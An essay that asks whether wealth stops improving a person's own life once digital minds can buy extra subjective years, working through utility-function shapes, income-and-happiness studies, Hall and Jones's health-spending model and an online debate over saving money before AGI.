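# Whether resources saturate in an economy of digital minds, and what follows for self-interest and fair distribution

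## What it means for resources to saturate

Resources saturate for a person when more of them would add nothing, or almost nothing, to how well her own life goes. Suppose someone owns a planet and has machines to run it for her. Most people would probably say at first that a second planet would do little or nothing for her own life. She has one body and perhaps ninety years, and it is hard to think of a meal or a house that would take two planets to supply. Economists would say that her marginal utility, the benefit she gets from one more unit of resources, has fallen close to zero.

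That answer depends heavily on her having one body and living ninety years. If her mind could run on a computer, she could turn the second planet into hardware and energy, and use those to live longer, think faster or run several copies of herself.

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware, whether it was designed or copied from a human brain. An emulation is a digital mind that reproduces the working structure of one particular human brain. Computers can run the same program quickly or slowly, so clock time is a poor measure of how much a digital mind experiences. A subjective year is the amount of experience a normal human has in one year. A mind running at a thousand times human speed has a subjective year in just under nine hours.

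Saturation here concerns egoistic preferences, which are about how one's own life goes, rather than moral or impartial aims. A planet owner who wants a second planet as a home for refugees has a good use for it, but that use is not evidence about whether she would benefit from it herself.

### How likely digital minds are

Nobody has made an emulation of a human, so the argument rests on a forecast. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 digital minds researchers, AI and policy specialists, professional forecasters, philosophers and other academics for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). Their definition of digital minds was a little narrower than the one above, covering only computer systems capable of subjective experience, and they asked participants to consider only those with at least roughly a human's capacity for well-being. The median estimates were a 90% probability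 that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% probability that someone will at some point create them. The median probabilities that they will arrive by a given year were 20% for 2030, 50% for 2050 and 65% for 2100.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who already find digital minds plausible or important. This is a real worry with 67 participants. However, they also cite a larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, in which AI researchers and members of the US public both put the even-odds date at 2050.

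These numbers also don't apply directly to the planet owner. Participants thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of computer system to be capable of experience, but they expected the first digital minds to be AI systems built with machine learning. So a 50% chance of some digital mind by 2050 doesn't mean a 50% chance that a living person could become one by then. It may be closer to the chance that a new kind of owner will exist, one that was digital from the start.

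### Three shapes of benefit

Money has diminishing returns when each further unit adds less than the one before. The total gain can still grow without limit, so diminishing returns alone don't show that the very rich must run out of uses for money, though people often conclude this. For example, the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never passes 1, while 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... eventually passes any number, though slowly.

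Economists commonly describe the difference using a family of utility functions with a single parameter, γ (gamma). At wealth *c*, marginal utility is 1/*c*^γ. If γ is 2, doubling a person's wealth cuts the value of her next dollar to a quarter. If γ is 1, doubling cuts it to a half, and if γ is 0, the next dollar is always worth the same. In all three cases, the tables below set total benefit to zero for a person who owns one unit.

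With γ = 2 the total benefit is 1 − 1/*c*. This is the bounded shape, and it truly saturates:

| Units owned | Total benefit | Gain from one more unit | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.0005 |

Ten units already deliver nine tenths of all the benefit that any amount of wealth could ever bring.

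With γ = 1 the total is the natural logarithm of *c*:

| Units owned | Total benefit | Gain from one more unit | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.095 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.010 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.69 |

Here the third column shrinks towards zero while the fourth stays constant. AI Prospects' *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* similarly notes that, on a logarithmic scale, going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth exactly as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

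With γ = 0 benefit is linear in resources, so that another unit adds the same amount at any scale:

| Units owned | Total benefit | Gain from one more unit | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 1 | 1,000 |

A second planet doubles its owner's resources, so the last column of each table answers the opening question. Suppose a planet amounts to 1,000 units of resources. On the bounded shape, the second planet adds almost nothing for its owner. On the logarithmic shape, it adds as much as a second unit does for someone who has only one. On the linear shape, it adds as much as the first planet did. I suspect much of the disagreement about rich people in an abundant future comes from confusing the bounded and logarithmic cases. They can feel alike because a person with 1,000 units would hardly notice one more in either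 case.

The shape of the utility function can change a conclusion. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones models how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for the growth AI might bring. With logarithmic utility, the gains in consumption can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2 or more, the same models justify only a very small risk, because people already near the upper limit of utility gain little from consuming more.

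Jones's result on longer lives matters a great deal for digital minds. If AI also halves mortality, so that people live about twice as long, the extinction risk that cautious people would accept rises from 4% to 25% or more, according to an account from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. The accepted risk rises because extra life adds more good years, while extra consumption only improves years that are already good. Someone whose benefit from consumption cannot exceed 1 per year can still get 100 over a hundred years and 1,000 over a thousand, if later years are as good as earlier ones. But Jones considers lives of around 200 years, and extending the reasoning to millions of years is a much larger step.

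### The argument from computation

The case against saturation takes that step. In its barest form it runs:

1. Wealth buys computation.
2. A digital mind can turn computation into more life or more thought for itself: further subjective years, faster thinking, copies or a larger mind.
3. More life or thought is better for its owner in proportion to how much of it there is.
4. So the owner's self-interested wants need not saturate, however rich she becomes.

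Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, published on Cold Takes, supports premises 1 and 2. Digital people could copy themselves like any other software, speed up by perhaps thousands or millions of times, or slow down to save on costs. They could live free of hunger and disease, and their only material need would be the computing resources to run. This need matters to the argument because a digital mind always has a possible use for more computing, even if it has no use for a bigger house.

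Premise 2 also makes an assumption about identity, that the extra life belongs to the person who paid for it. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that an emulation can be conscious and can count as survival for the person emulated, much as waking from a coma does. They also suggest that a mind's subjective lifespan is proportional to its running time by the clock multiplied by its speed of computation. A reader who thinks an emulation is merely a good likeness of a dead person will reject Premise 2, at least for owners who start out biological.

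Benefit is fully linear in wealth only if every link is proportional. If running a mind ten times faster cost a hundred times as much, a thousandfold increase in wealth would buy only about 32 times the speed. The owner's benefit would still have no upper limit, but it would grow far more slowly than her wealth. A hard limit at any link would stop benefit from growing by that route beyond that point. If a mind gained nothing from growing past a certain size, for example, its owner would have to spend any further money on years or copies instead.

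Premise 3 is the hardest to settle by engineering. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, observes that someone could coherently want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. That seems right, but it shows only that somebody could have such wants, not that ordinary people have them or would have them after thinking it over.

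Studies of income and happiness, and of what people will pay for longer life, give a present-day starting point for premise 3. An exchange over whether half a planet is nearly as good as a whole one involves all the premises. Robin Hanson's model of an economy of emulations tests premises 1 and 2 because it puts a price on a subjective year. A life of a million years tests premise 3 in its simplest form, with one person and a great deal of time, while faster minds, copies and larger minds are hard cases for both premises 2 and 3. Two more cases concern what follows from the conclusion: a million people who each own a galaxy, and the division of resources between rich and poor and between humans and digital minds.

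### What depends on the answer

How much a self-interested person should save depends on which shape describes her utility. Suppose that everyone will own 1,000 units in the future even if they save nothing. A woman with one unit to live on today can spend a second unit now, or invest it and own 2,000 units later. On the bounded shape, spending adds 0.5 to her utility and saving adds 0.0005, so she should spend. On the logarithmic shape, both add 0.69, so she has no reason to prefer either. On the linear shape, spending adds 1 and saving adds 1,000, so she should save. This calculation leaves out the chance that she dies first or loses her savings. It also assumes that the same shape fits her now and later, but a move to computer hardware might change it.

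Growing very rich would not necessarily make people altruistic, because extra money goes to whichever want flattens slowest, and that want may be selfish. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* makes the more hopeful argument that self-interested wants flatten quickly and altruistic ones slowly or not at all, so people millions of times richer than today would put nearly all their extra money into altruism even if they cared about it only weakly. A small model in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* shows how a selfish want could absorb the money instead. People in the model value "basics", such as food, shelter and luxuries, by the square root of what they spend, and they value "self-sims", simulations of themselves, at a steady 0.025 per dollar. The next dollar of basics is worth more than that until a person has spent $400, and less afterwards. Left to herself, she therefore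 spends $400 on basics and everything else on self-sims, whether she has ten thousand dollars or a hundred trillion. She stops at $400 even though her want for basics never saturates in the strict sense, since a square root has no ceiling.

Some of the wants that could use up a fortune in this way are hard to classify. Forethought mentions people who might collect galaxies or build ever more shrines to themselves. Money spent on such wants can't go to altruism, but it is doubtful that satisfying them makes a person's life any better, so they are weak evidence that her self-interest never saturates.

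How benefit grows with resources also affects how much unequal ownership matters. The blogger L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argued that AI able to replace human labour would entrench whoever already holds capital. Scott Alexander summarises the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*: nobody can rise by working and everyone has equally good AI investment advice, so all fortunes grow at the same rate and keep their order. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to widen the gaps, probably until the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors control all the galaxies. If benefit is bounded, an heir with a galaxy may live hardly any better than someone with a comfortable allowance, and the case against this inequality must rest mainly on power and fairness. If benefit is linear,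 the heir's life could be better by a factor as large as the gap in wealth.

Bostrom and Shulman rely on something close to saturation when they propose a compromise between humans and super-beneficiaries, beings that get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. They suggest that giving humans 0.01% of all resources, and super-beneficiaries the rest, might be more than 90% as desirable from an ordinary human point of view as giving humans everything. If humans valued resources in proportion to the amount they had, this split would be only 0.01% as good for them.

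## What money buys people now: consumption and years of life

A self-interested person today can spend money to make each year of her life better or to live more years. Spending on better years clearly has diminishing returns, although researchers disagree about whether the benefit ever stops growing. Economists usually model extra years differently, and buying them is the closest present-day equivalent to a digital mind buying computing time.

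### Income and happiness

In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day feelings improved with household income only up to about $75,000 a year. This plateau was the best-known finding on money and happiness for about a decade. It was based on more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey, which measured feelings with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person had felt sad for much of the previous day.

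Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used a smartphone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults "How do you feel right now?" at random moments. They gave about 1.7 million answers on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. Average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, and the slope was nearly the same below $80,000 (0.109) as above it (0.110), with no sign of a plateau. Killingsworth suspects that the studies that found a plateau missed the rise because they used yes-or-no questions. In those studies, over 70% of responses from the poorest group already had the highest possible score for positive feelings, which left richer people little room to score higher.

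Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the smartphone data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. They found the plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023, *Income and emotional well-being*). At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to 0.34 above it, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the middle of the distribution, happiness kept rising with the same slope, and among the happiest 30% it rose faster above $100,000. The three researchers suggest that high incomes don't relieve some kinds of misery, such as bereavement and clinical depression.

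Even this smaller plateau may not be real. Arslan (2024) points out in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated* that the joint paper took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it. When he estimated the curve's shape from the data, a flattening curve did not clearly fit better than a straight line. The data included too few people with incomes above $200,000 to say much about that range.

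These effects are small in any case. Median happiness differed by about five points on a 100-point scale between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, or roughly 1.2 points per doubling of income. Killingsworth and colleagues cite Kahneman and Deaton's estimate that a fourfold difference in income has less than a third of the effect of a headache. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* cites analyses of American and German surveys that found no relationship between income and daily happiness.

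All of this evidence is also correlational, so it may partly reflect happy people earning more. Killingsworth's volunteers were not a representative sample, although their incomes closely matched the US distribution.

### The very wealthy

Incomes around $100,000 a year are a weak test of a theory about people who own planets, but surveys of millionaires cover greater wealth. *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) reports two such surveys across 17 countries. In the first, 2,129 people with at least $1.5 million rated their satisfaction with life out of 7. Those with $8 million to $15 million were slightly more satisfied than those with under $3 million, but the wealth groups' average scores ranged only from 5.79 to 5.97. In the second survey, of 2,026 people with at least $1 million, only those with more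 than $10 million were happier than the least wealthy group, again by a small margin.

The second survey also asked how much more wealth the millionaires would need to be happier. About 37% said that no increase would raise their happiness by one point out of ten. Among those asked what would take them to a perfect ten, the most common answer was ten times their current wealth. Richer and poorer millionaires gave similar answers, as we would expect if the benefit of extra wealth depended on the percentage increase. But the survey offered only percentages and multiples as answers, which may have led people to think in those terms.

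*Money and Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) reports a much larger gap. It compares 33,269 Americans of varied incomes with two wealthy groups of 2,129 and 49 people. The wealthy were significantly happier than people earning over $500,000 a year, and the gap between wealthy and middle-income people was nearly three times the gap between middle-income and low-income people. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, low-income participants averaged just above 4 out of 7 for life satisfaction, while the wealthy groups averaged close to 6.

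This is the best evidence that happiness keeps rising far up the scale, but the larger wealthy group appears to be Donnelly's first sample, whose median income was only $100,000 to $150,000. If "low income" means $15,000, "middle income" means $75,000, and happiness rises with the logarithm of income, then a happiness gap above the middle group three times as large as the gap below it would require an income of over $9 million. Either wealth matters a great deal separately from income, or people in the different surveys differed in ways that had little to do with money. The second explanation seems at least as likely to me, because satisfaction hardly varied with wealth within Donnelly's sample.

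### Why a logarithmic relation is not saturation

Killingsworth's line is logarithmic, so the gains don't stop at any income, but further gains soon require very large increases in income. At 1.2 points per doubling, a person would have to multiply her income by more than thirty million to gain 30 points. The line must end somewhere because the questionnaire doesn't allow scores above 100, but that limit would exist even if lives could keep getting better.

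Some writers treat logarithmic returns as practically the same as saturation. Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, defines diminishing returns as growth slower than any root function, which includes logarithms, and regards such returns as eventually insignificant. He suggests that advanced civilisations might therefore have no incentive to colonise whole galaxies. His view of these returns is reasonable for someone deciding whether to acquire one more planet. But under logarithmic returns, an investor whose fortune doubles every twenty years gains as much from each doubling as from the last. Vallstrom is right that the doubling couldn't continue forever, since everything takes up space.

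### How fast marginal utility falls

Economists call the parameter γ the elasticity of marginal utility. If a person becomes 1% richer, the value of her next dollar falls by about γ percent. Total benefit has a ceiling if γ is above 1, but not if γ is 1 (the logarithmic shape) or lower.

Most of these estimates of γ are above 1. In *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, Groom and Maddison (2018) infer γ from behaviour and tax policy, including how much insurance people buy and how income tax divides the burden between rich and poor. Their central estimate is 1.5, with a confidence interval that excludes 1, the value in official British guidance. Daniel Acland, writing for Equitable Growth (2025), recommends weights that make a dollar worth 25 times as much to a household on about $14,000 as to one on about $140,000, which implies a γ of about 1.4. Studies of saving,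 investment and labour supply point to values around 2.

The table shows how much of the maximum possible benefit a person has at each of these values, setting benefit to zero at one unit of wealth as before:

| γ | 10 units | 100 units | 1,000 units | 1 million units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 60% | 84% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 1.5 | 68% | 90% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |

Taken at face value, these numbers mean that spending on consumption does saturate, and that a person with a million units has almost everything such spending could give her. They also conflict with the happiness studies. If γ were 1.4, each doubling of income would add about three quarters as much as the previous one, and Killingsworth should have found a flatter line above $80,000. A point on a happiness scale may not stand for the same amount of well-being at every level, or the economists' methods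 may be wrong. Hammitt (2026) argues that every approach to estimating how marginal utility changes with income depends on strong assumptions. Acland and Greenberg (2023) review and combine many estimates in *The Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Income for Distributional Weighting*, and they also describe considerable uncertainty.

I would not put much weight on any of these values for fortunes far outside the data. Acland notes that economists know little about marginal utility outside the range from $14,000 to $140,000, which covers about 85% of American households. A small difference in γ has little effect within that range, but it determines whether utility has a ceiling.

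John Maynard Keynes drew a different distinction in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), between absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and the desire to feel superior to others. He thought the desire for superiority might be insatiable, but he expected economic growth to meet absolute needs well enough that people would turn their energies to other things. Staying alive is hard to reconcile with this forecast, because it is an absolute need that nobody can satisfy once and then stop paying for.

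### Hall and Jones on buying years

Americans spent 5.2% of their resources on health in 1950 and 15.4% in 2000, while life expectancy rose from 68.2 to 76.9 years. *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) argued that this growing share could be a sensible response to getting richer. Jones later wrote *The A.I. Dilemma*.

In the simplest version of their model, a person has an income *y*, which she divides between consumption *c* and health spending *h*. Health spending determines how many years she can expect to live, *f*(*h*), and consumption determines her utility in each year, *u*(*c*). The value of her whole life is years multiplied by utility per year:

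lifetime utility = *f*(*h*) × *u*(*c*), where *c* + *h* = *y*

At the best split, moving a dollar from one use to the other would gain her nothing. Hall and Jones show that this happens when

*h* / *c* = (elasticity of years) / (elasticity of utility)

The elasticity of years is the percentage by which a person's life lengthens when she spends 1% more on health. The elasticity of utility is the percentage by which the utility of each year rises when she consumes 1% more. If consumption saturates, the elasticity of utility falls towards zero as she gets richer. Unless the elasticity of years falls as quickly, she should spend a growing share of her income on health.

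For this to work, utility has to include a constant for the value of being alive. With γ = 2, utility per year is *b* − 1/*c*, where *b* is the constant and being dead counts as zero. Most of economics can ignore this constant because it doesn't change how people choose between goods, but here it matters a great deal because it determines how much a person would give up for another year of life. If *b* is 1, someone who consumes 2 units a year would pay 2 units, or one year's consumption, for an extra year. Someone who consumes 10 units a year would pay 90, or nine years' consumption.

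The next table illustrates the condition with made-up values, *b* = 1 and an elasticity of years fixed at 0.1.

| Income | Consumption | Health spending | Health share | Length of life (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 9% | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 29% | 1.26 |
| 19 | 10 | 9 | 47% | 1.46 |
| 1,090 | 100 | 990 | 91% | 2.34 |

Consumption keeps rising, but much more slowly than income. The richest person here spends more than nine tenths of her income on staying alive.

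### The projection and what happened since

For their full model, Hall and Jones split the population into five-year age groups and estimated from US data how mortality responds to health spending at each age. They set γ at 2 and assumed that income per person would keep growing at 2.31% a year and that people value saving one life at $3 million. The best health share by 2050 was above 30% in most of their simulations and ranged from 23% to 45%.

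The result depends on γ. With γ at 1.01, almost the logarithmic case, the optimal health share slowly fell over time because the returns to medicine diminished faster than the returns to consumption. So the optimal share rises in the model only if consumption saturates fairly quickly, and the happiness studies suggest that it might not.

Actual spending gives mixed support. In official US accounts, health spending rose from about 13% of GDP in 2000 to 17.6% in 2023. These shares are somewhat lower than Hall and Jones's because they are divided by GDP. The increase is about a third, close to the 38% expected over that time if the share were on course to double in fifty years. But most of it came before 2010, and apart from a jump during the pandemic the share has been nearly flat since, even though incomes kept rising.

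This doesn't refute the model, which calculates what a society ought to spend rather than what it will spend. It could mean that Americans now spend too little, or that there is little more medical care worth buying. The Incidental Economist's *The value of health care* points out that past health spending may have been well worth its cost even if the next dollar isn't worth spending.

Hall and Jones give evidence on both sides. Health's share of spending has risen in nearly every advanced country, despite very different ways of paying for care, and some studies find that the value people place on a life grows about twice as fast as income, as γ = 2 predicts. But richer Americans don't spend a larger share of their income on health than poorer ones. Hall and Jones reply that insurance may hide the effect by limiting what individuals can choose.

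A rising health share would also be weaker evidence about the value of a long life than it appears. The model assumes that twice as many years are worth twice as much, at the same quality of life, but Hall and Jones note that the share would rise even if extra years had sharply diminishing value. If a life four times as long were only twice as good, the ratio of health spending to consumption in the illustrative table would halve at each level of consumption, but it would still grow without limit.

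### Why medicine does not make wealth linear

Even if each year is worth as much as the last, a biological human can't buy years at a constant price. In the table above, income rises almost 500-fold, but life gets only 2.34 times as long. If the elasticity of lifespan with respect to health spending is 0.1, doubling a lifespan takes about a thousand times as much spending. Lifetime utility in this example grows without limit as wealth increases, but the relationship is far from linear.

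Estimates from real data show smaller returns for the old. Hall and Jones find that 1% more health inputs lowers the death rate from causes other than accidents and homicide by about 0.25% to 0.40% among the very young and the middle-aged, but by only 0.042% in the oldest groups. Halving that death rate would therefore take about 6 to 16 times the inputs for the younger groups and about 15 million times for the oldest. The last figure is too far beyond the data to be taken literally, but it shows how little extra money can do for a 95-year-old with the medicine of 2000.

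Prices show a similar pattern. In 2000, extending life by one year through extra health spending cost about $8,000 for children under five, $39,000 for people in their early fifties and $379,000 for people in their early nineties. After adjusting for inflation, the cost of saving the life of someone in her early forties rose from $160,000 in 1950 to $1.9 million in 2000, or 4.9% a year, roughly twice as fast as income per person. In Hall and Jones's projections, life expectancy in 2050 is only about 81.5 years even when the health share doubles.

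Better technology could change this, and a very rich person might pay for research as well as treatment. A cure for ageing would make the estimates for the oldest groups obsolete, but an accident could still destroy her body. If accidents killed one person in 2,000 each year and nothing else killed anyone, people would live about 2,000 years on average. Spending on medicine could not raise that average, while a digital mind might be able to keep buying years at much the same price.

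## Half a planet or a whole planet: the argument for digital minds

The question of whether a digital mind could keep buying more years of life came up almost by accident in an argument about saving money. In December 2024, L Rudolf L posted an essay on capital after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can. He was mainly concerned with power and social stagnation, but he began by saying he found it odd that people often claim money won't matter after AGI, and many of his readers wanted to discuss that claim instead.

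Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, replied in the comments that people who make the remark, including him, usually mean that saving money to spend after AGI is a bad strategy. The economy might be a command economy that doesn't use money. Even if money survived, people might not keep their fortunes. Humans could lose control of AGI, a war could kill the savers, or the people controlling AGI could redistribute wealth, either equally or to their favourites. Each saved dollar that survived would probably do less for its owner, because planets might cost what houses cost now and a small sum would satisfy her selfish wants.

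His claim about cheap planets is about saturation. *thoughts on the eve of agi* (2025), a blog post that contrasts his view with L Rudolf L's, explains it in terms of growth. Saving might make a person much richer, it argues, but not much happier, because she would have had so much anyway.

One reader thought that cheap planets were a reason to save more, since a planet later must be better than a house now. Kokotajlo replied that owning a whole planet instead of half would add "not that much," because someone with half a planet and superintelligent servants to run it can do almost everything that the owner of a whole planet can. By contrast, someone who saves half her income today has to live in a cheap apartment instead of a nice house, which makes a real difference to her life.

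Another reader said that having a whole planet instead of half would matter if it let him live twice as long, because he could buy more "negentropy" to maintain his way of life. Negentropy (negative entropy) here roughly means usable energy, which computers turn into waste heat as they run. Kokotajlo called this a good point and accepted that a planet's worth of money could be almost twice as valuable as half a planet's worth if the owner's utility were linear in lifespan, or close to it, even at very large scales. Her lifespan would also have to depend on how much money she had, rather than on something like a government guarantee.

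This concession matters more than its casual tone suggests. If resources can buy more years of life, someone who owns half a planet instead of a whole one may live only half as long.

A separate reply in the same discussion relied on a weaker assumption than linear returns. The commenter doubted that all his wants were either easy to satisfy or altruistic. He argued that a single kind of want with logarithmic returns would be enough to make savings valuable, as long as money could satisfy it better after AGI than before. He suggested emulations as a possible example.

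Logarithmic wants give a saver less reason to save than he implies, however, because the benefit depends on the percentage her savings add to her final wealth. If a future government gave everyone a stipend worth a thousand times her savings, the savings would make her only 0.1% richer, a gain of about 0.001 on the logarithmic scale, compared with 0.69 for a doubling. Kokotajlo's point that she will have plenty anyway therefore still has force even if her wants are logarithmic.

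### Putting a price on a year

A short calculation shows when half a planet is worth half as much as a whole one. Suppose that a digital mind costs *k* to run for one subjective year. Its owner also spends *c* per year on everything else that makes her life good, which might include pleasant surroundings or the company of other minds. Each year costs *k* + *c*, so a fortune of *W* buys *W*/(*k* + *c*) years. If each year is worth *u*(*c*) to her, and the values of the years simply add up, then

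value of her life = *W* × *u*(*c*) / (*k* + *c*)

She can't change *W* by choosing how to live, so she should pick the *c* that maximizes *u*(*c*)/(*k* + *c*). That fraction doesn't contain *W*, so the best *c* is the same at every level of wealth. An owner with twice the wealth should live at the same standard for twice as long, and her life is then worth exactly twice as much.

For example, let *u* be the natural logarithm of *c*, and let *k* be 10. A year with *c* = 1 is worth nothing to her, neither better nor worse than being dead, and running her mind costs ten times that amount. This is what she could do with a fortune of 1,000,000:

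| Yearly spending apart from running costs (*c*) | Years of life | Value of each year | Value of her whole life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83,300 | 0.69 | 57,800 |
| 5 | 66,700 | 1.61 | 107,300 |
| 8.6 | 53,600 | 2.16 | 115,700 |
| 20 | 33,300 | 3.00 | 99,900 |
| 100 | 9,100 | 4.61 | 41,900 |

If she spends too little each year, she gets many years that are barely worth having, but if she spends too much, she gives up years that she would have enjoyed more than the extra luxuries. Her best level of yearly spending is where one more unit would improve her years by as much, in total, as she would lose by having fewer of them. This happens when *u*′(*c*) × (*k* + *c*) = *u*(*c*), where *u*′ is marginal utility. With these numbers, the condition becomes ln *c* = 1 + 10/*c*, which gives a *c* of about 8.6.

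The next table compares this with a life that lasts 80 years whatever its owner can afford:

| Wealth | Value if she can buy years | Value of a fixed 80-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,157 | 380 |
| 100,000 | 11,570 | 570 |
| 1,000,000 | 115,700 | 755 |
| 2,000,000 | 231,400 | 810 |

Going from one million to two million adds about 7% to the fixed life and 100% to the open-ended one. Kokotajlo's intuition about half a planet describes the right-hand column well, while the person who replied to him was thinking of the middle column.

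The result also holds if we replace the logarithm with the bounded function, where a year is worth 1 − 1/*c*. The best *c* is then about 4.3, and a million units buy roughly 69,800 years. Doubling her wealth still doubles the value of her life, whereas with a lifespan fixed at 80 years it would add only 0.004%. The dispute about γ therefore barely matters here. Hall and Jones's model of health spending has the same structure, except that each extra year gained through medicine costs more than the last.

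### What the result assumes

The calculation depends on every year being worth as much as the last, which is the first of Kokotajlo's conditions. If a life four times as long were only twice as good, doubling her wealth would add 41% to the value of her life. She would also want a shorter and more comfortable life, spending about 20 a year on top of running costs. Her wants still wouldn't saturate, but half a planet would be about 70% as good as a whole one. It is a separate question whether a very long life keeps its value, and whether the person living it would still be the one who paid for it.

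The price of a year must also stay the same however many years she buys. That is reasonable for one person whose purchases are too small to affect the market, but not for everyone at once. If all fortunes doubled while the supply of energy and hardware stayed the same, the price of a year would double too, and nobody would live any longer.

This creates a difficulty for Kokotajlo's cheap planets. Another commenter argued that people would turn planets into computing power for their own minds rather than buy them as holiday destinations, so demand would be very high. If he is right, a planet might cost as little as a house only if planets far outnumbered the rich people who wanted more life. A very low price would be some evidence that most owners had run out of selfish uses for planets, or that the law stopped them from turning planets into computing power for themselves.

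A third assumption is that wealth doesn't grow while she is spending it. A fortune of a million earning 1% a year after inflation would bring in 10,000 a year, more than 500 times what her ideal year costs. She could live on the income indefinitely, so extra wealth would make her years better without giving her more of them, unless she could run her mind faster. The calculation therefore applies best to a late stage, when growth has stopped and everyone lives off a fixed stock of usable energy.

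She must also survive to spend the money. Suppose she has a one in 10,000 chance of being destroyed in each subjective year. At her ideal budget she could pay for 53,600 years, but she would live for only about 9,950 on average. Doubling her fortune at the same budget would add only half a percent to that average. She would do better to spend more each year, which brings diminishing returns back. Backup copies might reduce the risk, but a war or a social collapse could destroy them too.

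### When the law guarantees a lifespan

Kokotajlo's condition about government guarantees is stricter than the argument needs. Suppose the law gives everyone 10,000 free years and lets people buy more. Each unit of a person's own wealth still buys as many extra years as before, and those years are still worth having. The second half of a planet would therefore add as much to her life as the first, although a whole planet wouldn't make her life exactly twice as good as half a planet, since she gets the free years either way.

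The guarantee would remove the benefit of extra wealth if it covered an unlimited life, or if the government gave everyone the same lifespan and banned buying more. A self-interested saver should therefore care about the most she can legally buy, and much less about the guaranteed minimum. If her wants are logarithmic, however, the minimum matters a lot, because a generous one makes her savings a tiny percentage of what she has.

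Past experience gives reason to doubt that any new good would have such an effect. A commenter on *agi cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observed that new goods have slowed the fall in marginal utility as people consume more, but haven't reversed it. He expected the same to hold if AI made economies grow much faster. Aeroplanes and antibiotics gave the rich new things to spend money on, but an extra dollar still did less for them than for the poor. Years of life sold at a constant price would have to break this pattern. They might, because most new goods improve a year without adding more years, but there is no historical example of a good breaking the pattern.

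### What this means for a self-interested saver

A woman deciding whether to save another unit of wealth can compare its value now with its value later. If she lives on *c* today and has logarithmic utility, spending the unit adds about 1/*c* to her utility. If she saves it, it grows to *R* units, and with probability *p* she can eventually use them to buy digital years. In the worked example, each of those units adds about 0.116, so saving is worth *p* × *R* × 0.116 on average. If she lives on 8.6 a year, spending the unit now also adds about 0.116, so she should save whenever *p* × *R* is greater than 1. If *p* is one in ten, saving is better only if her investments grow more than tenfold, measured by how many digital years they buy.

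This rule doesn't depend on how rich she would be without saving, which is the main practical difference from the bounded and logarithmic cases. Kokotajlo's argument that she will have so much anyway therefore doesn't apply here. His other arguments still do, because they all reduce *p*.

Five things have to go right for *p* to be high. She and her property have to survive until the technology exists, an emulation has to be possible, it has to count as her, the law has to let her buy extra years, and she has to value those years almost linearly. If each had an independent 50% chance, *p* would be about 3%, and her investments would have to grow 32-fold. Over thirty years this requires a real return of about 12% a year, which is high by historical standards but not obviously too high for an AI boom. A fall in the price of computation would also help her, since the same money would buy more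 years.

The commenter who suggested logarithmic wants argued that people making personal plans can mostly ignore scenarios in which everyone dies soon, because their choices matter more in scenarios that last a long time. He said the possibility of early extinction reduces the value of saving, but not by much unless it is likely. Kokotajlo insisted that savers should discount their savings by the probability of losing them. The rule partly supports both views. An even chance of losing everything halves the value of saving, which is decisive if *R* is 1.5 and unimportant if *R* is 1,000.

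However, following the same rule can make her life miserable. If *p* × *R* were 5, she would have to cut her spending to about 1.7 a year, not far above the level at which a year is worth nothing to her. Few people would accept this for a one in ten chance that their money grows fiftyfold and buys them years of life in a computer. Some would refuse because they think *p* is much lower, but many would probably refuse even if they were sure of the odds. That is some evidence that they don't value distant years linearly, although people are also bad at saving for ordinary retirement.

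The argument is perhaps weakest on property. *keeping capital is the challenge* states the problem in its title, and one of L Rudolf L's commenters thought the big question was whether property rights to different kinds of capital would stay stable. Another compared several investments that are worth the same today. Currency might become worthless, since AIs would have little reason to trade resources for it. A nuclear power plant that supplied the AIs should be valuable, but only if its owners managed to keep it.

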